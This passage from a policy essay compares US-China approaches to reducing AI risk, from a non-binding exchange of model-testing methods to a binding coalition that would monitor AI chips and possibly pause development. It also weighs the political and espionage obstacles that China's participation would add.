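Washington could also avoid the problem of credibility by asking for no promises. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to remain an exchange of technical methods between experts. Each government would describe how it tests models and reduces dangers such as cyberattacks, help with building weapons and errors in critical infrastructure. Each would then adopt any of the other's methods it found useful, without waiting for the other to do the same. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy.

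One model for a credible offer is the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi each thought that humans should control the decision to use them, so neither country's policy depended on the other's. They only had to negotiate when and how to announce their shared position. Such an understanding needs no vote in Congress, and a later President gains little by breaking it.

The proposal would keep chip controls and Chinese access to American models out of the talks, and postpone any red lines until the two sides trust each other more. The exchange could grow over time into a wider network of technical agencies, but it should stay "rigidly non-regulatory". The result would be close to an advisory agency.

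Even such modest talks can fail if the wrong people attend. MacCarthy and Schonander think the Geneva meeting went badly because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political officials, but Asia Society describes the Americans as generalists too. Both accounts support sending people whose job is testing models.

Exchanging best practices works only for precautions a country would take anyway. A government that fears losing a race may want to slow down only if its rival does too, and such an exchange cannot arrange for both to slow down.

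### A binding agreement led by both countries

Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States alone paused AI development, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that most other countries would join. Its members would track AI chips and monitor how developers use them, so that neither side would have to take the other's word.

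Some proponents of such an agency accept that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might leak secrets, but think the danger of human extinction outweighs both. They also argue against waiting, because monitoring will become harder as chips spread, and harder still if developers come to need fewer of them. Anyone who shares their estimate of the danger will find dialogue alone inadequate.

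The proposed halt could last decades, but American voters can choose a new President every four years, and no legal route could guarantee that the United States would stay in the agreement that long. A later President might stay anyway, for fear that leaving would restart the race and free China from the agreement's limits. But that fear would keep a President in the agreement only if he or she thought the race was dangerous, and a President who expected to win it would leave.

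Scher and colleagues recognize that the political will for their plan does not yet exist and propose building up to it in stages. An early stage of shared testing and incident reports could look much like what MacCarthy and Schonander want. The two camps could support the same agency for its first year or two, then disagree about giving it power over companies.

### What China's presence adds

Many of the obstacles would remain if Britain were the other founder. A treaty would still need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, the agency would still need search warrants and yearly funding, no law would limit training runs, and a later President could still leave easily.

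Washington would have the same trouble deciding who should represent it. The government's main AI testers, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, know the models best but cannot block their release. According to Asia Society, the White House forced out the center's new head four days into the job in April 2026, and officials reportedly told the center in June to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

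Including China adds three obstacles: the Wolf Amendment, much stricter export licensing and a greater fear of espionage. CSIS lists some of the reasons for that fear. Chinese state hackers have been inside American energy, water and communications networks since at least 2023, apparently to prepare for a possible conflict. Another hacking campaign may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American. Three leading AI developers have reported attempts to copy their models by training other models on their answers. Senators of both parties have proposed restrictions on Chinese cars because of the data they collect, so these senators would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors at OpenAI.

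These concerns affect the three agencies unequally. Washington and London have had a nonbinding agreement on testing AI models since 2024, and it attracted little opposition. A similar agreement with Beijing would be more controversial, but the President could still make it. The partner matters much more for an agency that conducts inspections, because senators who would let a British expert examine a company's computing records might refuse a Chinese one.

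China's absence would probably hurt a limit-setting agency more than its presence would. A limit agreed only with Britain would hold back American developers but not their main competitors. The Senate objected to a similar imbalance in its 1997 resolution on climate agreements.
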